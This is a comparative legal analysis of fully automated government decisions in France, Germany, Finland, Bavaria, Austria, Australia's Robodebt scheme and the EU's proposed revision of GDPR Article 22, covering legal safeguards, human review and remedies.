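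An authority can also reject an administrative appeal by not answering it, because the law treats silence as a rejection after a certain time, usually two months. Article 47 forbids an algorithm to decide the appeal by itself, but a silent rejection involves no algorithm, and it is possible that nobody has read the appeal.

In one of the judgments that Ducros and colleagues collected, a man identified as M. B wanted his minimum income restored, and the département of Hauts-de-Seine rejected his appeal by not answering it. He complained to the court in Cergy-Pontoise about the missing algorithm notice, among other things. In July 2022 the court rejected his application, holding that flaws in the silent refusal made no difference to whether he was entitled to the money.

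## Germany and Finland: full automation only without discretion

The French exemption relies on people appealing after the program has decided, whereas Germany and Finland restrict the first decision. Their general rules let a program decide alone only where the case needs no judgment from an official, although the two countries define that differently.

### The German rule

Germany's general rule is section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act. According to the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely automatically if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The section has applied since 1 January 2017, and the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling trace it to a law modernising tax procedure.

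German statutes usually grant discretion (*Ermessen*) with the word "may". A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is a freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met, which the courts review only to a limited extent. Examiners have one when they mark an essay, and so do managers who appraise a civil servant. Section 35a excludes decisions that involve either discretion or a margin of assessment from full automation.

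The authority also needs specific permission. For example, § 10a of the German broadcasting fee rules, *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets the regional broadcasters issue household fee notices automatically and repeats the ban on discretion and margins of assessment. German lawmakers have to approve each area first, whereas a French authority that meets the conditions of Article 47 can rely on it directly for almost any individual decision.

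Most German states (*Länder*) have copied section 35a into their own procedure acts. Baden-Württemberg's bill, published by the state parliament, also requires an authority that uses automatic decisions to take account of significant facts that a person reports and that the program would not have found.

Tax and social security have separate procedural codes with a looser test. Section 155(4) of the tax code, reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, lets tax offices set, correct or withdraw an assessment entirely by computer, using the taxpayer's return and the data they already hold, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that the social code contains the same test and that under both codes the authority has discretion over whether to automate.

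Tax offices do not need the stricter test because the law determines the amount of tax, as it does in France. Their difficulty is identifying returns that contain doubtful facts.

### How a tax return reaches an official

Section 88(5) of the tax code allows tax offices to sort returns with a risk management system and sets minimum requirements for it. Omnilex's *Abgabenordnung* contains the code as amended up to February 2026. Under these rules, a return can reach an official in four ways:

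1. **Risk rules.** The program flags points that look doubtful, for instance because a figure differs from the one an employer reported, and an official checks them.
2. **Random selection.** The system must pick enough returns at random for officials to examine in full.
3. **An official's choice.** Officials can select any return for a full examination.
4. **The free-text field.** The return has a space where taxpayers can report anything that they think calls for an official. If they use it, an official has to handle the return.

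The program assesses the remaining returns alone.

The law requires a full examination of returns selected at random or by an official. If the risk rules flagged a return, the law requires a check of only the flagged points. An official may therefore "handle" a return by looking at one receipt, so officials read fewer returns in full than they handle.

Random selection lets the tax administration estimate how often its risk rules miss errors. If officials find errors in 3% of the randomly selected returns that the rules had cleared, about 3% of the automated assessments probably contain errors too.

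The free-text field protects people whose situation does not fit the form. German tax law allows a deduction for exceptional and unavoidable costs, which can include replacing furniture after a fire. Someone has to judge how much of the replacement was necessary, so a family claiming it has good reason to explain its situation in the field. An official then reviews the case before the assessment is issued, whereas Article 47 guarantees French taxpayers human review only if they contest the notice.

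This protection depends on taxpayers knowing what the field does. A family that enters the cost in the ordinary box and writes nothing else must rely on the risk rules to flag it, and the tax administration need not disclose those rules where disclosure could endanger equal and lawful taxation. While the change was still a draft, the consultancy newsletter WTS's *tax weekly* (2015) explained that it would let tax offices, for the first time, weigh the effort of an investigation against the tax it was likely to bring in.

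That is a sensible way to use staff, but a rule designed around yield will select taxpayers who claim too much. The tax office has no financial reason to look for a pensioner who forgot a deduction, so the program can assess that return quickly but wrongly, as the French program does for a single parent who overlooks a box.

### How many returns no official sees

In 2024, one in six German income tax assessments was made without an official, according to *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025). Some Länder have published their own figures. *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg, 2025) gives the share for Baden-Württemberg, whose finance minister later put the 2025 share at 18%. *Steuererklärung mit einem Klick* (MOPO, 2026) has the latest figure for Hamburg.

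| Fully automated income tax assessments | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.9% | 14.3% | 16.7% | – |
| Baden-Württemberg | 12.61% | 12.88% | 15.93% | 18% (2025) |
| Hamburg | – | – | – | 22.78% (first half of 2026) |

In Baden-Württemberg, the 2024 share amounts to about 750,000 of 4.7 million cases. Officials had some part in the other 3.9 million.

Paper returns explain little of the low automated share. Taxpayers filed 81.1% of German income tax returns electronically in 2024, so even if every automated assessment came from an electronic return, officials still handled about four in five of the electronic returns. The risk rules, and perhaps the number of expenses German employees claim, are more likely reasons. If the automated share kept growing by 2.4 percentage points a year, as it did in 2024, it would not pass half until 2038.

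The use of full automation may rise faster. Since July 2026, some taxpayers with simple tax affairs, such as pensioners and employees without children, have been able to accept, with one click, a return that the tax office has filled in. MOPO reports that about 11.5 million people can use the service, and their returns are good candidates for full automation.

Parliament allowed automation in 2016 because tax offices were increasingly short of staff, according to *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025), an answer from Berlin's finance department (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen). Tax offices across Germany still had 6,869 unfilled posts in 2024. Nearly eight years after section 155(4) took effect, officials still spent time on five out of six assessments, so permission to automate has saved much less work than one might have expected.

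People also disagree about whether this program is AI. Deputies in Baden-Württemberg asked about the 18% after the finance minister reportedly said that AI processed those returns. The ministry replied in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) that no AI was involved and that a risk management system had found no reason for an official to step in.

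The deputies also asked how taxpayers learn that a program alone assessed them and whether they can ask for a person to do it. The ministry pointed to general information on the tax offices' websites and said that rights of access and objection were respected. It did not mention a notice on the assessment itself; French law requires such a notice. German taxpayers may therefore not know whether an official assessed them, although they can get one to do so more easily than French taxpayers.

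### Finland's missing law

Germany passed its law before automating much. Finland's Tax Administration was already issuing decisions that no official had looked at when taxpayers complained about mistakes to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who checks that authorities follow the law. The deputy ombudsman asked for an explanation in 2018 and gave a decision in November 2019.

According to Hirvonen (2022), the decision found that the process was fully automated and not based on appropriate and precise legislation. The decision also raised doubts about good administration, legal certainty, transparency and officials' accountability.

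The finding concerned the legal power to automate decisions, so it applied even to tax bills that were correct. Finland's constitution requires any exercise of public power to be based on an act of parliament, and it makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their actions. Existing laws allowed the Tax Administration to tax people, but they were written on the assumption that an official would make each decision and be responsible for it.

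Other authorities had the same problem. The Chancellor of Justice, Finland's other guardian of legality, questioned the Social Insurance Institution about its automated decisions. In a memorandum, the Finnish Ministry of Justice (2020) examined whether the law as it stood satisfied the principle of legality, good governance, openness and officials' liability. Parliament then added general rules to the Administrative Procedure Act and the law on public information management. They took effect in May 2023 and allow a fully automated decision on four main conditions:

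- **Written rules.** People must draw up the processing rules in advance, on the basis of the law, which rules out a program that derives its own rules from data.
- **No case-by-case judgment.** The case must contain nothing that calls for individual consideration, unless an official has already assessed that part.
- **Named responsibility.** The authority must take a formal decision to introduce the procedure, and document its rules and who is responsible for them.
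- **A route to a person.** Someone who does not get what they asked for must be able to have the authority reconsider the case free of charge.

The second condition allows an official and a program to share a case. An official can decide whether two people live together, and the program can then calculate the benefit and issue the decision. The French Senate committee's 2018 test would have divided the work in much the same way, and Finland has written this idea into law.

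The third condition attaches responsibility to a whole procedure, as the signature on the French tax roll does. It answers the constitutional objection reasonably well because, if a rule is wrong, the authority can identify who approved it. That is harder when staff blame the software or each other.

The weak point is that the authority itself decides in advance which cases need judgment, and it has an interest in finding that few do. Researchers at the University of Helsinki studied how the reform came about. In the university's account, reproduced by India Education Diary as *Empowering Citizens*, they describe a legislative process on the administration's terms, from which citizens' views were "conspicuously absent". According to the account's title, digital administration turns individuals into quality controllers. This seems fair, since it took taxpayers' complaints to start the reform.

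According to *Automated decision-making*, a page from the Finnish business register (YTJ), the Tax Administration can decide tax matters partly or completely by automation.

Sweden's rule is more permissive. Its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, allows authorities to automate decisions and does not exclude decisions that involve discretion.

### A benefit with a hardship clause

Suppose a law gives a heating allowance to every household below an income ceiling but lets the authority waive the ceiling in cases of hardship. A family that lost its furniture in a fire applies, with an income just above the ceiling. The German column applies if the general procedure act governs the allowance.

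| | France | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household below the ceiling | The program can grant the allowance | The program can grant it if a legal provision permits automation | The program can grant it |
| Family above the ceiling after a fire | The program can refuse, and a person considers the fire if the family appeals | An official must decide | An official must assess the hardship, and the program can do the rest |

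The French refusal may still be unlawful under the older case law on discretion, but the family would have to sue to find out.

Cases where a household is above the ceiling but doesn't mention hardship are more difficult. On a strict reading of section 35a, an official has to approve every refusal because the authority could waive the ceiling for any of these households. On a looser reading, the authority has discretion only when there are signs of hardship, and a program can refuse the other applications. The looser reading favours applicants who know to mention hardship.

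The strict reading need not take much staff time. If 100,000 households apply and 30,000 are above the income ceiling (invented figures), spending ten minutes on each refusal would take 5,000 hours, or about three people's work for a year. But an official who sees only an income figure will add nothing to the decision, so the application form would have to ask about exceptional circumstances.

If the legislature changed one phrase so that the authority *must* waive the ceiling where applying it would cause undue hardship, the authority would no longer have discretion. It would probably have no margin of assessment either, because German courts generally decide for themselves what an expression like "undue hardship" means. Section 35a would then allow a program to decide the case if a legal provision permitted it. But someone would still have to consider whether losing one's furniture is an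 undue hardship, which takes the same judgment as before.

The Finnish condition works better here because it depends on whether the case needs individual consideration, and this one does because of the fire, whatever verb the legislature chose. Under the German social code, the case would probably also go to an official if the family mentioned the fire, since the fire is a reason for an official to handle it.

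### Arguments about the discretion test

The German test is easy for outsiders to apply. A claimant or lawyer who finds the word "may" in the statute knows that a program cannot lawfully decide alone. Under French law, the answer can depend on what an official did with the file, which claimants can rarely prove. An authority can also use the German test to work out, before buying software, which procedures it may automate.

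The test also reflects the limits of what courts can correct. Where only one answer is lawful, a judge can replace a wrong result with the right one, whether a program or a clerk produced it. Where the authority has discretion, German judges check whether it weighed the relevant considerations properly, but do not weigh them again. If a program made the decision and nobody weighed those considerations, the court has no weighing to review, and the person has lost the only consideration of their case that the law offered.

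The hardship clause illustrates the more serious of the two main objections, which is that a decision without discretion still requires judgment. Someone has to decide what the facts are and which legal terms they fit. A tax office has no discretion over the deduction for exceptional costs, but it has to decide whether a new sofa was necessary. The tax code deals with this by sending doubtful returns to officials. Section 35a has no such filter, although the duty to consider facts that people report partly serves as one.

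The second objection is that fixed rules can hide judgments somebody made earlier. Whoever sets the threshold in a secret risk rule decides which households an official will examine, and the discretion test does not cover that choice. The test could also encourage lawmakers to remove hardship clauses, since a benefit with a flat ceiling is easier to automate. The program would then satisfy section 35a, but a family that needed more help after a fire could not ask for an exception.

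This second objection is less serious than it looks, because a parliament that removes a hardship clause does so in public and voters can object. The French town in the earlier example, by contrast, could replace its discretion with a formula without any new law. The first objection is harder to answer and supports the Finnish wording. A combined rule could ban full automation wherever the law grants discretion and wherever a fact needs an individual assessment that no official has made.

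### Bavaria and Austria in 2026

Germany's limit on full automation is already weakening. Each Land has its own procedure act, which its authorities normally apply even when they carry out federal law, so a Land can depart from section 35a for most of its administration. In July 2026, Bavaria's government introduced the *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2026). According to the teachers' association's comments on the bill (Bayerischer Philologenverband, *Stellungnahme des Bayerischen Philologenverbandes zum Entwurf des Fünften Modernisierungsgesetzes Bayern*, 2026), the key change is a new sentence in Article 10 of Bavaria's procedure act that would allow artificial intelligence and fully automatic systems in administrative procedures.

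The Bavarian parliament has since passed the law. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the law in principle lets AI make discretionary decisions in every administrative procedure. Florian Herrmann, the minister who heads the state chancellery, said the most sensible places to start were grants and public contracts, admission to markets, and simple building permits.

The Greens called the law a blank cheque and wanted people to decide wherever experience and tact matter. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only move the bureaucracy to the courts. Herrmann answered that officials make mistakes too, and that courts overturn some of their decisions.

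Herrmann is right about officials, but the comparison leaves out how a court reviews discretion. An official's stated reasons can be incomplete or dishonest, but the official did have reasons, and a judge can test them against the file. A language model can write fluent reasons that had no influence on its result, so the court may be checking a text that does not describe how the decision was made. The bill describes its measures as cost-neutral, but they will not be if Arnold's prediction comes true.

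Austria chose a different safeguard. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 the lower house approved a law allowing fully automated decisions and the payment of benefits without an application. Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, citing the technology site heise, reports that the law also covers cases with discretion and that the upper house's consent was considered a formality.

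The government promises a narrower use. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, told the committee that regulations would specify the suitable areas and that only mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications, would qualify. He ruled out individual building permits, which Bavaria has put near the top of its list. Authorities must test the system, label its decisions, monitor whether they are lawful and be able to intervene at any time. But a later government could widen the regulations without going back to parliament.

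People who receive an automated decision in Austria can object within two weeks and need not give reasons. The objection cancels the decision retroactively, and the authority must decide again. This is a much stronger remedy than a French administrative appeal, which normally leaves the decision in force while the authority considers it or stays silent. Objecting is also easy enough that people who could never write a legal argument may do it. The main weakness is the two-week deadline, which is short for a family that has just had a fire.

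## Robodebt: an automated calculation that was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme would have met the German discretion test. What a person earned in a given fortnight is a question of fact, and Australian law then fixes the benefit, so officials had no choice to make. The program applied one simple rule. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used it to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and it collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation.

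### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, had compared its records with tax data for years. Employers reported to the tax office what they had paid each worker, and benefit recipients declared their earnings every fortnight. From the files where the two did not match, the department picked the 20,000 or so a year that looked most likely to contain an overpayment. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. The department used the mismatch only to select files for a check, which is also how the French fraud scores are used.

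In 2015 the government decided to pursue all 866,857 mismatches it had found for three past financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. It expected a package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years. Most of that depended on this measure, which had to use very few officials to achieve the savings. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later described the method in a report. The report's overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

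The department wrote to recipients and asked them to explain the difference online. If they did not answer or could not explain it, the program estimated their fortnightly earnings from the employer's figure and raised a debt, usually with a 10% penalty. It did the same if they confirmed the employer's figure, which many did because the yearly total was correct. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 of these letters a week.

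### Income averaging

Suppose a woman earns $13,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned $500 every fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (these benefit rules are invented).

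| Per fortnight | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit paid | Benefit due, according to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December | $1,000 | $500 | None | None |
| January to June | $0 | $500 | $500 | $300 |

The program calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, a total of $2,600. The penalty raises the alleged debt to $2,860, although she declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

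The result depended on the dates the employer gave. If the employer had reported that the job ended on 31 December, the program would have spread the $13,000 over the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the tax year, since income tax depends on the yearly total. The figure was accurate for tax, but it did not show what the person earned in each fortnight on benefits, which is what matters under the Social Security Act.

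Averaging could also favour the claimant. Under the same invented rules, a person who claimed all year and earned $1,000 every second fortnight should lose $5,850 of benefits, but the program would deduct only $5,200. The false debts fell mainly on people who had claimed for part of the year. In The Conversation, an expert who wrote a report for the Commission singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

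### A person in each decision

Deanna Amato, a local government worker who had claimed benefits as a student, learned of her $2,754 debt when Centrelink took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. Centrelink had sent eight letters to an old address, which she had no duty to update because she no longer received benefits. Victoria Legal Aid, which helped her sue, reports that Centrelink then used its powers to ask her former employer and her bank about her earnings, and the debt fell to $1.48.

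An officer following the old procedure would probably have made the same enquiries before claiming anything. But having a person in the process was not enough to prevent false debts. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff relied on the employer's figure if the recipient did not answer. The later program followed the same rule, so both could produce the same false debts.

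Staff also could no longer correct the program's results. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned the data matching would create incorrect debts. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compiled by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, the worker reported that officers were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence that the person or the employer had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, but it was also introducing a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

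Checking every file properly would have been expensive. At two hours each (an assumption), 866,857 files would take about 1,080 people a year. But at that cost, the government would have had to ask whether the files were worth checking. The Commission thought the 20,000 already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money. The department had designed the automated system to avoid the need for extra staff, but it still had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries about it.

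### Legal review of the rule

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser in the same department wrote that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the department thought the scheme would need new legislation.

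The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging. It said the new approach would not change how officials assessed income and would not require legislation. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejected the Commission's findings against him.

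Doubts about the legality of averaging came back several times. In 2017 an in-house lawyer advised, without citing any statute or case, that the department could use averaging as a last resort. According to the Commission, the chief counsel of Human Services must have known that this reasoning was highly questionable, but did not press for independent advice because she knew the executives did not want it. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, concluded in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. The draft was never finalised or acted on.

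Legal review was the safeguard most likely to have prevented the whole scheme, since lawyers identified the fault before the department sent any letters. Their advice didn't stop the scheme because nobody had to follow it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Cabinet proposals state whether they need new legislation, include any relevant legal advice, and say whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, has agreed with that advice. It also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

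These rules would make it harder to disregard an inconvenient legal opinion. They would help less if officials again left the important part out of the proposal. The 2015 version did not mention averaging, so a lawyer reading it could not have objected to the method. Lawyers should therefore also see the rules that the programmers will use. One line of the Robodebt program divided yearly income by the number of fortnights, and a reviewer who compared that line with the Social Security Act would have seen the conflict.

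### An open calculation

The debt notices did not explain the calculation. If the department had told the woman in the example that it assumed she had earned $500 every fortnight of the year, she would have seen the mistake at once. Instead, she would have had to work out the method herself and then disprove it with payslips up to five years old. The department's website, at least at the start, advised recipients to keep payslips for six months.

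This reversal of the burden of proof caused much of the harm. The department treated silence as evidence of a debt, although its own pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. The Commission concluded that if the scheme worked the same way at full scale, about 60% of the reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The department had also deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

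A clear explanation would have helped many people who received their letters, but it could not have helped Amato, whose letters went to the wrong address. Publishing the method would not have been enough to stop the scheme either. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had worked out by December 2016 how averaging caused errors, and it wrote to the minister about them. That month and the next, the press reported many wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The government defended the scheme for almost three more years.

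### Appeals that corrected one debt at a time

People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Some of its members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned. The department disagreed but did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level. It obeyed each order for the person who had challenged the debt and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that someone had already won the same argument.

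The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the administration, began an inquiry in 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts from the available information, and ministers used this report to answer critics.

The department tried to deal with the first Federal Court case in the same way as the tribunal cases. After the government's lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish Madeleine Masterton's debt, the department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser in court cases, who advised in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings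 were steady. The government then conceded Amato's case. According to The Canberra Times, the court's order of November 2019 recorded that the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that she owed the amount claimed.

The scheme therefore stopped only when a case threatened the rule itself, five years after the first legal warning. The Commission recommended that the department identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and report them to senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish them. I would go further and require an authority that loses on the legality of a general rule either to appeal or to stop applying the rule. The French requirement that a person answer each appeal would not force this choice, because an official can correct a single file and leave the program unchanged.

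### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund what people had paid on averaged debts and cancel the rest. It settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start, so it never defended averaging at a full hearing. The court approved the $112 million settlement in June 2021.

The Commission's hearings then revealed documents that the claimants had not seen, and two claimants sought to reopen the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was, and knew it would harm people or were reckless about that risk. On 23 June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement between the parties worth up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation. Because the case ended without a trial, no court ruled on whether individual officials had committed misfeasance.

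Most people who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without giving evidence. Others can ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt materially contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share the money.

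SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so more than $1 billion of it is money the government never collected. The government introduced the scheme to save money, but the settlements alone cost it about $660 million, before any spending on staff, consultants and inquiries.

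### The law that Australia has not passed

The Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Authorities would have to offer a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and let experts examine their rules and algorithms. A public body would monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted or agreed in principle to 56 recommendations, including these, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

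The Australian government held a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, and in July 2026 it was still promising to develop a framework for automated decision-making, according to *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September that would create one, but according to an article on her website (Kate Chaney MP, 2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

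The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal legislation, says that a system that itself makes administrative decisions needs express authority in legislation. This resembles the German requirement of specific permission. It would make departments bring the question of authority to lawyers, but a law that lets a computer decide does not by itself make the computer's rule correct.

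### Robodebt under Article 47

Robodebt would have failed some of the conditions in French law and met others.

| Condition in French law | Robodebt |
|---|---|
| A notice that an algorithm produced the decision, and an explanation on request | Failed: people could not find out how the department had calculated the debt |
| No sensitive data | Probably met in most cases, since the program used earnings, although some types of benefit reveal an illness |
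| An appeal that a person decides | Met on paper |
| Enough control to explain how the program applied to the person | Doubtful: the system sometimes deleted declared income or counted the same earnings twice |
| Only rules that the law contains (2018 ruling) | Failed: the Social Security Act required actual fortnightly income |

Under French law, the missing notice would now make every fully automated debt void, but an authority could fix this by adding one sentence to its letters. It could then give the averaging formula to anyone who asked and have an official use the same formula to answer appeals. The scheme would meet the four conditions of Article 47 while still claiming money that people did not owe.

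The last row is therefore the most important, and it comes from the ordinary principle that an authority must apply the law in force. Article 47 does not require anyone to check that the program does so before it starts. Under the Finnish rules, a named person would at least have had to take responsibility for the averaging rule.

The French Senate committee's 2018 test would have exposed the fault more directly. The Australian department had not established what people earned in each fortnight, so the test would have barred it from leaving the decision to the program. French income tax passes this part of the test with the same kind of employer data because the tax depends on total yearly income.

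## The European rules being rewritten

Article 47 can allow French authorities to automate decisions only because Article 22 of the GDPR lets member states authorise it. EU legislators are now revising Article 22, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The AI Act of 2024 contains separate rules on human oversight, and the EU has postponed the most important of them.

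### From a ban to a list of permitted cases

Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions: contract, consent and authorisation by law. The Commission's version instead allows decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to rest solely on automated processing, but only in those three cases.

The word "only" means that decisions outside the list would remain forbidden, so the change is smaller than it sounds. It would even settle the old dispute over whether the article is a ban or merely a right to object, since an organisation outside the three cases would break the law even if nobody objected. The Court of Justice had already called Article 22 a prohibition in principle in the SCHUFA ruling. But courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly, and a judge might read a list of permissions more generously. People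 would also lose the plain statement that they have a right not to be judged by a machine alone.

A second change, to the contract exception, would have more practical effect. An organisation may automate a decision that is "necessary" for a contract. Under the European regulators' guidelines, automation is not necessary if there is an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal, and one such way may be to have a person decide. Under the Commission's wording, automation could count as necessary even if a person were able to make the decision.

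An insurer that receives 40 claims a week, which two employees could easily handle, would currently struggle to show that it needs a program to refuse claims without human involvement. Under the new wording, it would not have to explain why the employees could not do the work. If several programs were equally effective, it would have to choose the least intrusive, so the necessity test would compare programs only with each other, not with employees.

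Large organisations would gain less from the proposal, because the regulators already accept a high volume of cases as a reason to automate decisions. Their guidelines give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need a program to draw up a shortlist. The proposal would therefore matter most where staff could handle the cases themselves.

### Reasons and objections

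The Commission proposed both changes to increase legal certainty. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the wider package aims to improve competitiveness and lighten the regulatory load. The Commission estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It did not carry out an impact assessment, so there is no estimate of how much the change to Article 22 would save or how many people would receive a decision from a program instead of a person.

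Legal certainty is a reasonable argument for the first change but a weaker one for the second, which resolves an uncertainty in favour of the organisation.

Digital rights groups objected to both. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argued on behalf of the European network EDRi that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it. A lender that has never hired anyone to assess loans could then claim it needs a program because it lacks staff.

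In work for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the proposals on past cases. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the news site netzpolitik, describes one in which four Uber drivers lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. A Dutch court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The two researchers conclude that the Commission's text would have strengthened Uber's position, because the company could have argued that its contract with the drivers required automated fraud detection even if a person could have done the work.

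The court's finding that the human review was inadequate would still stand, since neither change alters the word "solely". Uber would have gained a second defence for a decision the court had already classed as automated.

The European data protection authorities also gave a joint opinion on the package. In the spring, the governments negotiating the text drew on that opinion for a version that kept the ban.

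### What the governments did with it

EU laws of this kind need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency drafts compromise texts until enough governments agree. Cyprus wrote the first one in February 2026 and left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed this but still called for rejecting the whole package.

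The relief was partly premature. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency's April note explaining its second text, describes a new compromise on Article 22. The compromise keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions and still treats the article as a right, but it brings back the Commission's idea about contracts. The presidency attributed the compromise to requests from "several delegations", which it did not name.

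A fifth text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still had this combination in June. Its preamble describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, except under specific conditions. It adds that even if a human could make a decision that a contract requires, this does not prevent an organisation from automating it.

The governments did not see this as a major reform. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), written the same month, the presidency listed about twenty ways its text would simplify data protection but did not include Article 22. It also wrote that many governments did not want simplification to alter the core principles of the GDPR, and that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine.

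Ireland took over the presidency in July, and the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Summaries of that position by SCL, a British technology law association, and by the law firm Lewis Silkin in its *Digital Rulebook* (2026) cover scientific research, cookies, data breaches and several other subjects, but not Article 22. The governments therefore probably kept the ban. The sentence about contracts may well have remained too, since it had been in the drafts since April and was minor enough for a summary to omit.

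Public argument in October was about another clause. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the Austrian privacy group that Max Schrems leads, attacks a new article that would generally treat developing and operating AI as a "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data. The article would help AI companies much more than public authorities, because the GDPR does not let authorities use that ground for their official tasks.

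In March, France, Poland and Romania submitted written comments on the data protection part of Omnibus VII to the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026). France had no pressing reason to ask for a new Article 22, because its exemption for administrative decisions relies on the exception for decisions that a law authorises, which every version has kept.

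Parliament has not adopted a position, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does. According to noyb, as reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders want to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027.

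### Would Article 47 have to change?

French law would need little or no amendment under any of these versions.

| Version of Article 22 | Basic rule | Contract decisions that a person could also take | Effect on Article 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Ban with exceptions | Hard to automate where staff could do the work as effectively | None |
| Commission, November 2025 | List of permitted cases | Easier to automate | A cross-reference might need correcting |
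| Council, February 2026 | Ban with exceptions | As in force | None |
| Council, April to June 2026 | Ban with exceptions | Easier to automate | None |

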